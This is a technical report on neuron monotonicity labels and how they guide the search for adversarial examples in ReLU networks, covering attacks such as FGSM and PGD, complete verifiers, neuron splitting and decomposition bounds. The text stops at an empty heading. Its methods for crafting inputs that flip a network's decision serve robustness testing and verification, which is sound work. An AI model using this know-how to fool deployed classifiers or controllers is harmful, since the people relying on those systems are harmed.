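# Neuron monotonicity as a guide to finding adversarial examples in neural networks

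## Adversarial examples and the direction of a neuron's effect

A neural network is a function that computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Many networks that do well on ordinary inputs give a different answer after a tiny, well-chosen change to the input. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and engineers search for such inputs to find out whether they can trust a network with tasks like reading road signs or steering one aircraft away from another. Neuron monotonicity can help with this search. A neuron is monotone with respect to the network's decision if raising its value can push that decision in only one direction. Engineers who know the direction know whether to raise or lower the neuron's value to change the decision, and they can sometimes use the same reasoning to choose how to change the inputs.

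### ReLU networks

In a feedforward network, numbers enter at the input layer and pass through one layer after another without looping back. Each neuron multiplies the values of the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual activation function here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. For a whole layer $i$ this gives

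$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(v) = \max(0, v),$$

where $z_0$ is the input, the matrix $W_i$ holds the weights and the vector $b_i$ holds the biases. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers. The output layer normally omits the ReLU. In a classifier it has one neuron for each class, the value of that neuron is the class's score, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision.

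It is hard to tell what a trained neural network computes by reading its weights. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two example networks, each with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. The first has only the weights 0, 1 and −1, and a reader can work out that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, but what it computes in general is much less clear. The sign of each weight is just as easy to see in the second network as in the first, and the methods in this report start from those signs.

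### Adversarial examples, the box and the margin

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label, and used a standard optimiser to look for the smallest change that would produce that label. They succeeded with every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye.

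Random changes cause far fewer errors than adversarial ones. One of their networks for handwritten digits had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, with a smooth activation function rather than ReLU. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of the images. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, so information about directions is useful.

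Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial examples even without training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position of an image, with those weights chosen at random. They proved that, with probability at least 0.95, a single step along the gradient (the direction of steepest change) flips the network's decision. For a typical input with $d$ numbers, the length of the step is of order $1/\sqrt{d}$ times the length of the input, or roughly one percent when $d$ is 10,000, up to a constant factor. The proof requires a smooth activation function, but they conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU.

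To turn "a tiny change" into a definition, one fixes a starting input $x^0$ and lets each input number vary within its own interval:

$$B = \{\,x : |x_j - x^0_j| \le \delta_j \ \text{for every input } j\,\}.$$

This is the perturbation box, which Liu, Arnon and colleagues (2020) call a hyperrectangle in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*. Tests on images mostly use one width for all pixels, while a controller that takes in speeds and angles may need a different width for each input. A box is convenient because, unlike in a ball, moving one input to the end of its interval doesn't restrict the others.

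The second definition measures how close the network is to changing its decision. Let $c$ be the current class, the one that wins at $x^0$, and let $t$ be some other class. The margin is

$$m(x) = s_t(x) - s_c(x),$$

the score of the chosen wrong class minus the score of the current one. It is negative at the start. Any $x$ in the box with $m(x) > 0$ is adversarial, because $c$ no longer has the top score there (even if some third class has overtaken both).

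Searching for an adversarial example therefore means maximising the margin over the box. If the maximum is positive, the point that reaches it is an adversarial example. Otherwise, class $t$ never overtakes $c$ in the box, and the search moves on to the next class. The attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) works this way, trying to maximise each score difference in turn. Some papers use the opposite sign convention. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the wrong class's score from the correct class's, so a positive margin there means that the correct class scores higher.

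### Fast attacks and complete verifiers

An attack is a quick search for a high margin, with no promise of finding the highest. The classic one is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes how the training cost $J$, a measure of the network's error, responds to each input at the starting point, and then moves every input by the full allowed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the cost:

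$$x = x^0 + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, this one step caused a network with a different activation function, maxout, to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the method is exact for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layer. Each input has a single weight, so its effect has the same direction everywhere in the box. The error rate of their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on the altered ones.

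In a network with hidden layers, the best direction at the starting point may be wrong a little further on. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) therefore uses projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. PGD ends at a local maximum of the loss. Many restarts from random points led to maxima of similar height, so if higher ones exist, methods of this kind have trouble finding them.

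PGD can miss adversarial examples, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with an exact method on handwritten digits. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, PGD found adversarial examples for 4.11% of the test images, and the exact method for 4.38%. For a network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of up to 0.4, the figures were 39.22% and 48.98%, so PGD missed adversarial examples for almost a tenth of the test images. Zhou and colleagues deliberately trained 26 networks to contain 206 adversarial examples at known places while resisting attack everywhere else, and kept only the examples that a strong attack failed to find.

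A verifier tries either to prove that the box contains no adversarial example or to find one. Given enough time, a complete method always succeeds at one or the other. Incomplete methods lack this guarantee. An attack can find an example but can never prove that none exists. Many fast verifiers have the opposite limitation. Tjeng and colleagues explain that these verifiers check a set of outputs somewhat larger than the set the network can produce, so when the larger set contains a wrong answer, they can't determine whether the network can produce one.

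Complete methods are slow because of the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active (its sum is positive and passes through) or inactive (it outputs zero). Once every ReLU's state is known, the margin is a linear function of the inputs and is easy to maximise. But $n$ ReLUs have up to $2^n$ combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested its verifier on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Even these networks have 300 ReLUs each, which in theory allows about $10^{90}$ combinations.

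Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete. For such problems, a proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), Sälzer and Lange found and closed gaps in the proof. Katz and colleagues had guessed an adversarial input and run the network on it, but they had not shown that some such input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the state of each ReLU and solve the remaining linear problem. The difficulty therefore lies in the ReLU states, and the problem becomes tractable if the number of ReLUs has a fixed upper limit.

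The problem stays hard under some other restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange showed this for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete for deep networks only four neurons wide.

These results describe the worst case, and the problem is often easier in practice. Tjeng and colleagues were able to analyze a digit classifier with 48,064 ReLUs because, on average, only about 312 of them could change state within a small box of inputs. Among networks of identical design, one with 121 such ReLUs took 3.5 seconds per image and one with 546 took 136 seconds.

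Some complete verifiers use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. The solver takes a set of logical conditions on numbers, such as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", and either returns values that satisfy them or reports that none exist. Reluplex is an SMT solver with special rules for ReLUs, so it doesn't have to try every combination of their states.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still describes verification as an open problem. The competition awards ten points for either a valid adversarial example or a proof, and several verifiers run a quick attack before starting the more computationally intensive part. A better way to search for adversarial examples is therefore useful both inside a verifier and on its own.

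### The central idea

If we know which way each neuron pushes the margin, we know which way to push the neuron.

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to see this at work. Take two inputs and two hidden neurons,

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2),$$

and let $h_1$ be the score of the wrong class and $h_2$ the score of the current class, so that the margin is $h_1 - h_2$. To raise the margin, $h_1$ should go up and $h_2$ should go down. Now look at the inputs. Raising $x_1$ raises the sum inside $h_1$ and lowers the sum inside $h_2$, and both effects help. Raising $x_2$ does the reverse, and both effects hurt. ReLU never turns an increase into a decrease, so these directions hold at every point of the box, whichever neurons happen to be active. The best point in the box must be the corner with $x_1$ as high and $x_2$ as low as allowed.

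At $(0.5, 0.5)$, $h_1 = 0.5$, $h_2 = 1$ and the margin is −0.5. If each input may move by 0.1, the corner to try is $(0.6, 0.4)$. There $h_1 = 0.8$, $h_2 = 0.6$ and the margin is 0.2, so the point is adversarial. The predicted class does not change at the other three corners. If each input may move by only 0.05, the corner to try is $(0.55, 0.45)$, where the margin is −0.15. No point in this smaller box has a larger margin, so this one evaluation proves that the box contains no adversarial example.

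A single run of this network therefore serves as both an attack and a complete verifier. The same argument works for a network of any depth, provided every neuron has one known direction, while Sälzer and Lange's hardness result already applies to networks with one hidden layer. This network's small size is therefore not what makes it easy, and the hard cases must be networks in which some neurons lack a known direction.

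### Where the idea came from

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) introduced the labels as a tool for proofs in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*. They wanted to replace a large network with a smaller one whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output stays below a threshold throughout the box, the original's does too, and the smaller network takes less computation to check. They shrank networks by merging neurons, which is safe only for neurons that affect the output in the same way, so they first sorted the neurons by the direction of their effect. They called a neuron "inc" if increasing it increases the output, and "dec" if decreasing it increases the output.

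Three years later Chauhan, Afzal and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Finding Adversarial Examples with DNN Preprocessing*, used the labels to guide the search. The aim is to lower the output for the current class and raise the output for its rival. They trace these directions back one layer at a time to the inputs, then set each inc input as high as the box allows and each dec input as low. They leave any input without a label to a solver.

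The main difficulty, which Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge, is that many neurons are "mixed", meaning that they push the margin up along some paths through the network and down along others. In their small example network, two of the four inputs are mixed. Even very simple networks can have mixed inputs. Bollig's first network returns the larger of two numbers, so its output never falls when its second input grows. Yet that input reaches the output along one path with a negative sign and two with a positive sign, so one cannot tell the direction of its effect from the signs of the weights alone.

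## How neurons are labelled and what a label guarantees

One sweep through the weights, from the output back to the inputs, is enough to label every neuron in a network. The following network is small enough to label by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_3), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 4x_3 - 1), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2 - 1.25.$$

The rival class has the score $h_1$, and the current class has the score $h_2 + 1.25$. Each input ranges from 0 to 1, and the search starts at $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1.5 there, so the margin $m$ is −1.25.

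### The labelling pass

Think of the margin as one extra neuron at the end of the network, which receives the rival's score with weight 1 and the current class's score with weight −1. The labelling works backwards from there, one layer at a time:

1. The margin itself is inc.
2. Each edge with a nonzero weight passes back the label of the neuron it leads to. A positive weight leaves the label as it is, and a negative weight flips it.
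3. If all the edges leaving a neuron pass back the same label, the neuron takes that label.
4. If they pass back both labels, or if any of them leads to a mixed neuron, the neuron is mixed.

In the example, $h_1$ is inc and $h_2$ is dec. Input $x_1$ has a single edge, which connects to $h_1$ with a positive weight, so $x_1$ is inc. Input $x_2$ also has a single positive edge, but it connects to $h_2$, so $x_2$ is dec. Input $x_3$ has positive edges to both hidden neurons, so it receives both labels and is mixed.

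Elboher and colleagues labelled neurons in two rounds, first sorting them by the signs of their outgoing weights and then assigning the labels. Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced this to one multiplication per edge. They write +1 for inc and −1 for dec, and multiply the edge's weight by the label of the neuron it leads to. The sign of the product is the label the edge passes back. Both groups also split each mixed hidden neuron into an inc copy and a dec copy.

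The labelling pass uses each weight once, so it takes about as much computation as running the network on one input. It does not depend on the biases, the sizes of the weights or the starting point. For a given pair of classes, the same labels therefore apply to every starting point and every box.

To see why the labels are correct, suppose they are correct in one layer and we raise an inc neuron in the previous layer while holding the rest of that layer fixed. The neuron's positive weights lead to inc neurons, whose values can only rise or stay the same, and its negative weights lead to dec neurons, whose values can only fall or stay the same. If we make these changes one at a time, none of them lowers the margin, so together they don't lower it either. The same argument with the directions reversed applies to a dec neuron, and repeating the argument layer by layer covers the whole network.

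### Signs along paths

An equivalent rule uses paths from the neuron to the margin instead of layers. The sign of a path is the product of the signs of its weights. A neuron is inc if all its paths are positive, dec if all are negative, and mixed if it has paths of both signs. In the example, $x_3$ is mixed because its path through $h_1$ has signs plus and plus, while its path through $h_2$ has signs plus and minus.

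An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, so there are $50^6$ (more than 15 billion) paths from any one input to any one output. Listing them all is impractical, but the labelling pass gets the same answer as checking every path.

Signs multiply along a path because a decreasing function of a decreasing function is increasing, as Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) note in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. In a network with four layers of weights, all negative, every path has four minus signs, so every input is inc. The paper also proves that ReLU networks with at least four layers and no positive weights can approximate any monotone function. ReLU networks with no negative weights can only produce convex functions, whose graphs never bend downwards.

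Calculus gives the same rule. Wherever the margin has a derivative with respect to an input, that derivative is a sum over paths:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial x_j} = \sum_{\text{paths } p \text{ from } x_j} \ \Big(\prod_{\text{edges } e \in p} w_e\Big)\Big(\prod_{\text{neurons } v \in p} \sigma'_v\Big),$$

where $w_e$ is the weight of an edge and $\sigma'_v$ is the slope of the activation function at hidden neuron $v$. For ReLU the slope is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive. Each path therefore contributes a term with its own sign or nothing at all, and if all the paths from an input agree, the derivative can never have the opposite sign. Wendin, Larsson and Altafini (2025), in *Computing frustration and near-monotonicity in deep neural networks*, prove the corresponding result for all inputs and outputs together, under a condition on the signs known as structural balance.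 Their proof also covers residual connections, which carry a value past one or more layers.

All of this requires an activation function that never decreases. ReLU meets this condition, and so do max-pooling and average-pooling, which replace a group of values with their maximum or their mean. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (2016) describes GELU, a common alternative to ReLU, as non-monotonic. Its output falls from about −0.05 to −0.17 as its input rises from −2 to −0.75, then starts to climb. With GELU, a path with only positive weights can lower the margin at one input and raise it at another, so the signs of the weights no longer determine the direction of its effect.

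### Fixing the labelled inputs

The labels help the search because they guarantee that the margin reaches its maximum over the perturbation box at some point where every inc input is at its upper limit and every dec input is at its lower limit.

The proof is short. The margin is continuous and the box is closed, so there is at least one maximum point. Start there and raise the first inc input to its upper limit, leaving the others alone. By the definition of inc, the margin doesn't fall. Do the same with the next inc input, and so on, then lower each dec input to its lower limit. Every point along the way lies in the box, and the margin never falls, so the final point is also a maximum. In symbols,

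$$\max_{x \in B} m(x) = \max_{x_M} \, m(u_I,\, l_D,\, x_M),$$

where $u_I$ stands for the upper limits of the inc inputs, $l_D$ for the lower limits of the dec inputs, and $x_M$ for the mixed inputs, which still vary within their intervals.

The order of the moves doesn't matter, because a label holds whatever values the other inputs have. The sign of a gradient computed at one point may change when the other inputs do.

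The proof relies on the allowed inputs forming a box, where each input can change independently of the others. Suppose that the inputs could change by only 0.5 in total. The labels would still give the right direction for $x_1$ and $x_2$, but we couldn't move both by 0.5, and the labels don't determine how to divide the total between them. Requiring pixel values to stay between 0 and 1 doesn't cause this problem, because it only shortens some of the intervals.

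If no input is mixed, we can determine without a search whether an adversarial example exists for that rival. We set every input to the limit that its label gives and run the network once (a forward pass), as we did for the earlier network with two inputs.

### A mixed input with its best value inside the interval

In the running example, the result fixes $x_1$ at 1 and $x_2$ at 0, which leaves a search over $x_3$ alone:

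| $x_3$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1.25 |

At first, raising $x_3$ increases the margin because $h_1$ grows while $h_2$ stays at zero. The second ReLU becomes active at $x_3 = 0.25$, and from there $h_2$ grows twice as fast as $h_1$. The margin peaks at that point and is positive only for $x_3$ between 0.125 and 0.375.

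The highest margin at any of the box's eight corners is −0.25, so none of them is adversarial. A search that tried only the two limits of every mixed input would therefore miss the adversarial example. The best value of $x_3$ also depends on the other inputs, so it helps to fix the labelled inputs first. With $x_2$ at 0.5, for example, the second ReLU becomes active at $x_3 = 0.125$, and the best value moves there.

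Fixing the inputs that aren't mixed keeps a complete method complete, because the smaller search has the same maximum as the original. The fewer inputs are mixed, the easier the search becomes. Here it shrinks from three dimensions to one, but it wouldn't shrink at all if every input were mixed.

### Hidden neurons cannot be set independently

Chauhan and colleagues say that, at any layer, pushing the inc neurons as high as possible and the dec neurons as low as possible will produce a misclassification if one exists. This is correct for the input layer as long as every input has a label. In a hidden layer, the labels give the right directions, but the neurons share inputs, so it may be impossible for all of them to reach these extremes at once.

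In the example, $h_1$ can reach 3 and $h_2$ can fall to 0 over the box, but not at the same input. For $h_1$ to reach 3, $x_3$ must be 1, and then $h_2$ is at least 3. The margin would be 1.75 if both happened at once, but its true maximum is 0.25.

Setting hidden neurons to their limits is still useful in a proof. Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation replaces an inc hidden neuron with an upper bound on its value and a dec one with a lower bound. The altered network's output is never lower than the original's, so if the altered margin stays at or below zero, no adversarial example exists for that rival. A positive altered margin, like the 1.75 above, does not show whether one exists.

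Interval bound propagation, a fast way to bound a network's outputs, has the same weakness. It computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron from those of the previous layer, and ignores that neurons share inputs. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) worked out when these bounds are exact for networks with two layers of weights and no activation function. They are exact for every box of inputs if and only if the path rule holds, meaning that all paths without a zero weight between any given input and output have the same sign.

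If the paths in a ReLU network agree, so that no neuron is mixed, the interval upper bound on the margin is exact. The corner chosen by the input labels then brings every inc hidden neuron to its highest value and every dec one to its lowest at the same time, so the bound equals the margin at that corner. This bound takes little compute and is exact on the networks that one forward pass can decide, so the labels offer an advantage over interval bounds only when some inputs are mixed.

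### Strict and weak labels

Elboher and colleagues originally defined an inc neuron slightly too strongly, requiring the output to rise strictly whenever the neuron's value rises. An inactive ReLU breaks this requirement. In the running example, with $x_3 = 0$, the sum inside $h_2$ is $x_2 - 1$, which is never positive in the box, so lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 leaves the margin unchanged. With $x_3 = 1$, the same change raises the margin by 1. Input $x_2$ is therefore dec only in the weak sense that raising it never raises the margin.

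Later definitions use the weak form. Sartor and colleagues define a monotone function with "less than or equal to", and Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, calls monotonicity "inherently non-strict". Nothing important depends on the strict form, since the endpoint proof requires only that the margin never falls, and Elboher and colleagues' result about merged neurons guarantees only that the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's.

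Because the definitions use the weak form, moving an input to the limit its label gives may have no effect, so the label does not indicate how much the input matters. An input with no effect on the margin satisfies both definitions, so the search can leave it unchanged.

### One set of labels for each rival class

A label describes a neuron's effect on one particular margin. If the current class and the rival swap roles, the margin changes sign, so inc and dec neurons swap labels while mixed neurons stay mixed. The convention for choosing the winner also matters. In ACAS Xu the lowest score wins, so an attack has to raise the current class's score and lower the rival's.

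With a third class, the labels can change in less orderly ways. Give the running example another rival with the score $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_2 - x_1)$, which is 1 at the starting point. The margin for this rival is

$$m' = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_2 - x_1) - h_2 - 1.25.$$

Now $x_1$ is dec, $x_2$ is mixed and $x_3$ is dec, so all three labels have changed. With $x_1$ and $x_3$ fixed at 0, we only need to search over $x_2$, and at $x_2 = 1$ the margin is 1.75. This adversarial example, $(0, 1, 0)$, has $x_1$ and $x_2$ at the opposite limits from the example for the first rival.

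A proof of safety has to cover every rival class. Mao and colleagues state that the current class is the sole winner everywhere in the box if and only if the maximum of every margin is below zero. A classifier with ten classes has nine such margins, each with its own neuron labels.

It is possible to merge the margins into one query. Elboher and colleagues show how to do this by adding a few neurons. For two rivals with scores $s_t$ and $s_u$ and a current class with score $s_c$, the new output would be

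$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_t - s_c) + \mathrm{ReLU}(s_u - s_c),$$

which is positive exactly when at least one rival is ahead. But merging the margins also merges their paths. In the example, $x_1$ helps one rival and hurts the other, and for this combined output all three inputs are mixed. Treating the rivals separately takes two labelling passes and leaves only one mixed input in each.

### Monotone inputs that get no label

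A label is a guarantee, but a missing label is not evidence that an input works in both directions. Take

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x).$$

The left-hand side has one path of each sign, so the pass labels $x$ mixed, although the function never decreases. The pass uses only signs, so it doesn't detect that the positive path always outweighs the negative one.

Some of these losses are easy to avoid. Suppose a neuron in the last hidden layer has weight 3 to the rival's score and weight 1 to the current class's score. Labelling the two scores separately makes the neuron mixed. But neither the scores nor the margin has a ReLU, so one can subtract the weights and connect the neuron directly to the margin with weight 2, which makes it inc. Treating max-pooling as a single operation also avoids a loss, because the larger of two numbers never falls when either of them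 rises, so labels pass through it unchanged. Writing it with ReLUs, as $b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b)$, gives $b$ both a positive and a negative path to the output, which is how the second input of Bollig's first network became mixed.

In a pure ReLU network, rewriting the weights can't fully fix that last case. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that a ReLU network with no negative weights can't compute the maximum of two inputs, or even approximate it arbitrarily well. Part of their reasoning carries over to networks that have negative weights but give both inputs the label inc. The maximum has a crease along the line $x_1 = x_2$, so some ReLU would have to switch on or off along that line, with its sum staying at zero while both inputs rise together. In a network where both inputs are inc, every labelled hidden neuron responds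 to the two inputs in the same direction, so its sum can't stay constant along the line unless it ignores both of them there. Any ReLU network that computes the maximum exactly must therefore contain paths of both signs, even though the maximum is increasing in both inputs.

There is probably no fast test that finds every monotone input. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an argument for networks whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Any logical formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If the formula is true when all inputs are 1, it can be satisfied. If it is false there, the network can be increasing only if the formula is never true, because raising the remaining zeros to ones in any satisfying input would drop the output from 1 to 0. A fast test for monotonicity would therefore give a fast way to decide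 whether a formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows how to do that quickly in every case.

Wurm proves the corresponding result for a single input of a ReLU network. The proof starts with a network $g(z)$ with values between 0 and 1. It is zero everywhere if a given formula can't be satisfied, and otherwise it reaches 1 somewhere. The proof then adds a new input $t$, also between 0 and 1, and makes the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z) - t)$, which is non-decreasing in $t$ only when $g$ is zero everywhere.

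In that network the labelling pass correctly calls $t$ dec, and the hard part is to find out whether $t$ has any effect at all. A small change puts the direction itself in doubt. Let the output be

$$t + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If the formula can't be satisfied, the output is $t$, which is increasing. If it can, some $z$ gives $g(z) = 1$, and there the output is $2 - t$, which falls as $t$ rises, while at other values of $z* the output still rises. The pass returns "mixed" in both cases, and telling them apart requires solving the formula.

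Wurm also points out that checking monotonicity exactly is as hard as certifying robustness, and that the same solvers can do both. So in the worst case, finding the true direction of one mixed input could take as long as the adversarial example search it was meant to shorten.

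## Why mixed neurons arise and spread

In a dense network, where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, almost all neurons and usually all the inputs are mixed, because a neuron gets a label only if all its outgoing edges agree.

### The odds of getting a label

Take a neuron with 50 outgoing weights, all leading to labelled neurons, and suppose that each weight is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. Each edge then passes back inc or dec with equal probability, whatever the label of the neuron it leads to. One edge can pass back either label, and the other 49 must match it, so the probability that the neuron is unmixed is

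$$2 \cdot 2^{-50} = 2^{-49},$$

or about one in 560 trillion.

The signs aren't random after training, so this is only a rough guide to real networks. But they would have to be very lopsided to change the conclusion. If each of the 50 edges passed back inc with probability 0.9, about 99.5% of such neurons would be mixed. Even with probability 0.99, about 40% would be.

Labels are more common when neurons have few outgoing edges. With four edges of random sign, the probability of a label is 1 in 8. Small examples, like Chauhan and colleagues' network with four hidden neurons, therefore make labels look more common than they are. Convolutional networks also have fewer edges per neuron. A pixel under a single 3-by-3 filter has nine outgoing edges, so its chance of having a label is 1 in 256. With 32 such filters, it has 288 outgoing edges and practically no chance of having a label.

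### Mixing spreads backwards

Any neuron $u$ with a nonzero weight to a mixed neuron $v$ is itself mixed. By definition, $v$ has a positive path and a negative path to the margin. Prepending the edge from $u$ to $v$ to each gives two paths from $u$ to the margin. If the edge is positive, both paths keep their signs, and if it is negative, both signs flip. Either way, $u$ has a path of each sign, so it is mixed.

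In a dense network with no zero weights, a single mixed neuron therefore makes every input and every neuron in earlier layers mixed. So if even one input has a label, no hidden neuron is mixed.

The last hidden layer is an exception when the output is a single margin. Each neuron in that layer then has only one outgoing edge, whose weight is the difference between the neuron's weights to the two scores. A single edge can't have conflicting effects on the margin, so the neuron is always unmixed. If the difference is zero, the neuron has no effect and either label is correct. This exception holds only when each rival class is treated separately, because a query that merges several rivals gives these neurons several edges.

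In an ACAS Xu network, this exception guarantees labels for only 50 of the 300 hidden neurons. Each neuron in the fifth hidden layer has 50 edges to the sixth. If the edges' signs are random, the probability that all 50 fifth-layer neurons are unmixed is $2^{-49 \times 50} = 2^{-2450}$. If any of them is mixed, so are the 200 neurons in the first four layers and all five inputs.

### Splitting a mixed neuron

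Splitting gives every hidden neuron a label without changing what the network computes. The version that Liu and colleagues use starts at the output and works backwards, so that the neurons in the next layer already have labels when it reaches a mixed one:

1. Replace the mixed neuron with two copies that have the same incoming weights and the same bias.
2. Let one copy keep the outgoing edges that pass back inc. This is the inc copy.
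3. Let the other copy keep the outgoing edges that pass back dec. This is the dec copy.

In one example, a neuron has weight 2 to an inc neuron, weight 4 to a dec neuron and weight −1 to another inc neuron. The inc copy keeps the weight of 2. The dec copy keeps the 4 and the −1, because raising the neuron's value lowers the output through both of those connections.

The output stays the same because both copies have the value of the original neuron, and each outgoing edge belongs to exactly one of them. Every neuron in the next layer therefore adds up the same numbers as before.

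Elboher and colleagues split neurons in two rounds. They first separate the positive outgoing weights from the negative ones, then divide each resulting neuron into an inc and a dec copy. This can turn one neuron into four, although the neuron above would become three, with the weights 2, 4 and −1 respectively. They need the extra distinction to merge neurons later. They prove that the number of neurons grows by a factor of at most 4, while Liu and colleagues' single step lowers the limit to 2. Because the last hidden layer never needs splitting, an ACAS Xu network would grow from 300 hidden neurons to at most 1,050 with the two-round method and at most 550 with the single step.

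Splitting doesn't stop the backward spread. Suppose $u$ has a positive weight to a mixed neuron $v$. After the split, $u$ has the same positive weight to an inc copy and a dec copy of $v$, so it receives both labels and needs splitting too. This continues back through every hidden layer to the inputs. An input that was mixed before splitting stays mixed, because each path in the original network corresponds to exactly one path in the split network, with the same sign.

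Chauhan and colleagues leave mixed inputs unsplit, since there is no earlier layer that would need their labels.

### Two copies with one value

According to their labels, the inc copy should increase and the dec copy should decrease for the margin to rise. But both copies have the same incoming weights and bias, so they have the same value on every input and can only increase or decrease together.

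Suppose the original neuron in Liu and colleagues' example rises by 1. The sum inside the first inc neuron rises by 2, which helps. The sum inside the dec neuron rises by 4 and the sum inside the other inc neuron falls by 1, and both changes hurt. The net effect depends on which of the three neurons are active and how strongly each affects the margin, and we can't determine either from the signs of the weights.

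We could ignore the conflict and let the copies take different values. The result is an upper bound on the margin, because the choices include every real input (where the copies are equal) as well as many combinations that no input can produce. In the running example, we keep $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and set the mixed input $x_3$ to 1 in the copy for $h_1$ and to 0 in the copy for $h_2$. This gives $h_1 = 3$, $h_2 = 0$ and a bound of 1.75, while the true maximum is 0.25. We got the same bound earlier by setting the two hidden neurons to their limits separately.

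The bound is more useful when the box is small. If each input may move by only 0.1 from its starting value of 0.5, the copies of $x_3$ take the values 0.6 and 0.4, and the bound is −0.45. This is still above the true maximum of −0.85, but it is negative, which proves that the smaller box contains no adversarial example.

### Decomposition functions

Control engineers have a general theory of this kind of splitting. Coogan and Arcak, in *Efficient Finite Abstraction of Mixed Monotone Systems*, used it to predict how systems such as traffic networks and insect populations change from one time step to the next. They replace a function of one argument with a function of two, called a decomposition function. For the margin $m$, this is a function $g(x, y)$ with three properties:

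- $g(x, x) = m(x)$ for every input $x$.
- Raising any part of $x$ never lowers $g$.
- Raising any part of $y$ never raises $g$.

Let $l$ and $u$ be the corners of the box where all inputs are at their lower and upper limits. For every $x$ in the box,

$$m(x) = g(x, x) \le g(u, x) \le g(u, l).$$

By the same reasoning, $g(l, u)$ is a lower bound. Two evaluations of $g$ therefore bound the margin over the whole box, however many inputs there are.

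The simplest decomposition functions come from writing a function as the difference of two increasing functions and giving each its own argument. For the running example, this gives

$$g(x, y) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_3) - \mathrm{ReLU}(y_2 + 4y_3 - 1) - 1.25.$$

Its value at $(u, l)$ is 1.75, the bound we found by splitting $x_3$. Here $x_3$ is the inc copy of the mixed input and $y_3$ is the dec copy.

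Coogan and Arcak also show that the bound is exact if the function's slope with respect to each input never changes sign. In that case, the inputs with positive slopes come from $x$ and those with negative slopes come from $y$, so the bound is the value of the original function at a corner of the box. This is the same endpoint rule that the labels give when no input is mixed.

Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, apply the theory to networks that find their hidden values by solving an equation instead of computing them layer by layer. They build a second network, with twice as many inputs and outputs, that computes a lower and an upper value for each neuron. Positive weights connect lower values to lower and upper to upper, while negative weights connect lower to upper and upper to lower.

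In an ordinary feedforward network, these are the rules of interval bound propagation. Splitting every neuron, including the inputs, and moving the input copies to opposite limits therefore gives the same upper bound as interval propagation. This is why both methods give 1.75 in the running example.

### Tighter decompositions

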